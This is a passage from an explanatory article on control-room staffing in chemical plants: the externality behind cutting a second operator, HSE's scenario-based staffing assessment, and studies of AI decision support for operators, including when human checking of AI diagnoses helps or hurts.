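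That decision may still make financial sense for the firm. In this invented example, covering a second operator's post around the clock takes five people and costs £300,000 a year. The steam fails about once every five years. The chance that a failure leads to a serious accident is 10% with one operator and 2% with two. An accident causes £30 million of harm. The firm bears £12 million of that in damage, lost production and fines, and workers and neighbours bear the rest.

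The second operator then prevents 0.016 accidents a year (one fifth of 8%), with these results:

| | Cost of the second operator a year | Average harm avoided a year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | £300,000 | £192,000 | −£108,000 |
| Workers and neighbours | £0 | £288,000 | +£288,000 |
| Everyone together | £300,000 | £480,000 | +£180,000 |

The firm saves money by removing a post that is worth more than it costs, because some of the resulting harm falls on other people. Economists call this harm an externality. Higher fines, compensation or insurance premiums could make the firm take it into account, as could a regulator that requires a minimum crew.

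The firm is also unlikely to learn from experience that it made a mistake. With one operator, the chance of an accident is 2% a year, so a manager who removes the post will see a saving in the accounts every year and has about an 82% chance of seeing no accident in the next ten years.

In this example, an automatic shutdown system that reduced the risk by the same amount for £50,000 a year would be much better value than extra staff, and the firm would buy it without any pressure. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well, so both sides in a dispute about staffing can choose figures that suit them.

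### Testing a crew against its worst scenarios

HSE, Britain's safety regulator, has a method that doesn't need such estimates. The consultancy Entec developed it for chemical plants, and HSE published it in 2001 as *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations in the chemical and allied industries*. It tests whether the people on shift could detect a serious problem, work out its cause and bring the plant to a safe state in time.

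A team that includes operators first chooses demanding but realistic scenarios, such as a loss of power at night with the smallest permitted crew. For each one, the team works through yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is always watching the process, whether nuisance alarms or telephone calls could distract that person, and whether help can arrive soon enough. The team must give evidence for its answers. A second part of the method is to rate wider conditions, including training, fatigue and teamwork, against descriptions of good and bad practice.

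In a hypothetical plant, a reactor reaches a dangerous temperature ten minutes after its cooling fails. The operator needs one minute to notice the failure and four to find the cause. A colleague outside then needs six minutes to reach a valve and open it by hand, so the response takes eleven minutes, one too many. A motor that opens the valve in one minute would cut the total to six. The added automation would remove some physical work and also make the emergency easier to manage.

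The method does not calculate the right number of staff, and a firm that fails the assessment can improve its equipment or procedures instead of hiring. A firm can also use it to compare a proposed crew with the present one before making cuts. Its main weakness is that it relies on people imagining how they would perform. The team may be too optimistic or leave out the scenario that eventually happens. Timed drills in a simulator would be a stronger test, although they could not cover an unforeseen fault either.

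### AI that diagnoses the fault

AI may change the operator's job more than better displays do, because it can take over diagnosis and planning, which the five-step argument assumes will stay with people. Researchers in Ireland, Italy and elsewhere have tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which uses a network of probabilities linking possible faults, instrument readings and actions to detect problems and recommend responses. A second program uses reinforcement learning (learning by repeated trial and error) to make the advice more specific.

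For example, suppose the pressure in a tank is falling, and the software puts the chance of a failed controller at 80% and of a failed gas supply at 20%. In this invented table, each action has a different chance of working:

| | If the controller failed | If the gas supply failed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the gas flow by hand | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Switch to the backup supply | 60% | 95% | 67% |

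The software would recommend adjusting the flow. If a new reading raised the chance of a failed supply to 60%, the overall figures would become 42% and 81%, and the software would recommend the backup instead.

In the experiment, 41 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, dealt with three faults: a pressure controller that stopped working, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling problem that required help from a colleague in the plant. Twenty-one people had the AI's recommendations and 20 did not. Both groups had an alarm list and procedures on screen.

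*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports that during critical alarms, pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the group with AI (p = 0.003), a sign of lower mental workload. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so the extra panel of advice on the screen might explain some of the difference.

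The 2024 paper likewise concludes that the AI can reduce workload and improve performance, but warns that people may become less aware of the situation as they come to depend on its advice. Many earlier experiments found the same pattern with other kinds of automation, except that here the workload fell during a fault, which is when operators should have trouble if the overload argument is right. Students learning a new plant probably need more help than experienced operators, so the benefit in a real control room could be smaller.

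The 2024 paper also reviews two AI systems for nuclear plants. In a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, graduate students chose procedures faster, with fewer errors and less mental workload, when software helped them match symptoms to procedures. Kang and Lee (2022) found that a system that monitored the plant and prioritised tasks in emergencies reduced workload and response times. Neither study measured situation awareness.

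Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of advice with adaptive automation in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Their system estimates how the operator is coping and changes how it intervenes to suit both the person and the plant. For instance, a trainee might get step-by-step help while an expert gets only a warning. They suggest it could be particularly useful for junior operators in training, or when many alarms arrive at once. The system could avoid giving people advice they don't need, but it depends on the same uncertain measurements as other adaptive automation.

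### Whether a person has to check the AI

As with other automation, AI advice saves less work if the operator has to check it. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes this problem in software that predicts how a plant will behave and calculates the best settings. To check the results, operators have to work out in their heads how the process will unfold, much as they would to plan the settings themselves.

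Whether a person should make the final diagnosis depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. Suppose operators check 1,000 diagnoses by an AI, catching half of its mistakes but wrongly overruling 2% of its correct answers.

| | AI makes 100 mistakes | AI makes 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that operators catch | 50 | 5 |
| Correct answers that operators overrule | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnoses without checking | 100 | 10 |
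| Wrong diagnoses with checking | 68 | 25 |

Checking helps with the less accurate AI but hurts with the more accurate one, and it takes up the operator's attention in both cases. With the more accurate AI, checking would be worthwhile only if operators wrongly overruled fewer than about one correct answer in 200, or if the mistakes they caught were much more serious than the ones they made.

Before removing the check, a firm would need good evidence that the AI is accurate, including on faults that are new to it. The formaldehyde trial cannot provide this evidence, because it included only three planned faults and the AI advised people instead of acting alone. The trial also probably understates what AI can now do, because it used a small system that researchers had built for one simulated plant, and general-purpose AI has since become much better at technical reasoning.

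AI might also solve the problem that Norman could not solve in 1989. A language model can tell an operator in ordinary words that a valve has had to open further and further over the past hour, and answer questions about it. Tests with operators in simulated emergencies are needed to show whether it can time such messages so that they don't distract from more urgent work.

If AI could diagnose faults, plan a response and carry it out without approval, operators would no longer have to do their hardest mental work in most emergencies. Some of the remaining work might be physical, such as going to a jammed valve. Some Dutch workers predict that their jobs will become mentally harder, but that prediction would then be wrong for these operators. They might still struggle if the AI failed and they had to take over, so the plant would need another way to reach a safe state, such as an independent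 shutdown system.

Giving each operator more units could still undo the benefit if people kept part of the work. If AI halved the load from the steam failure to 40% per unit, one operator could handle the failure on two units at a load of 80%, but four units would bring the load back to 160%.
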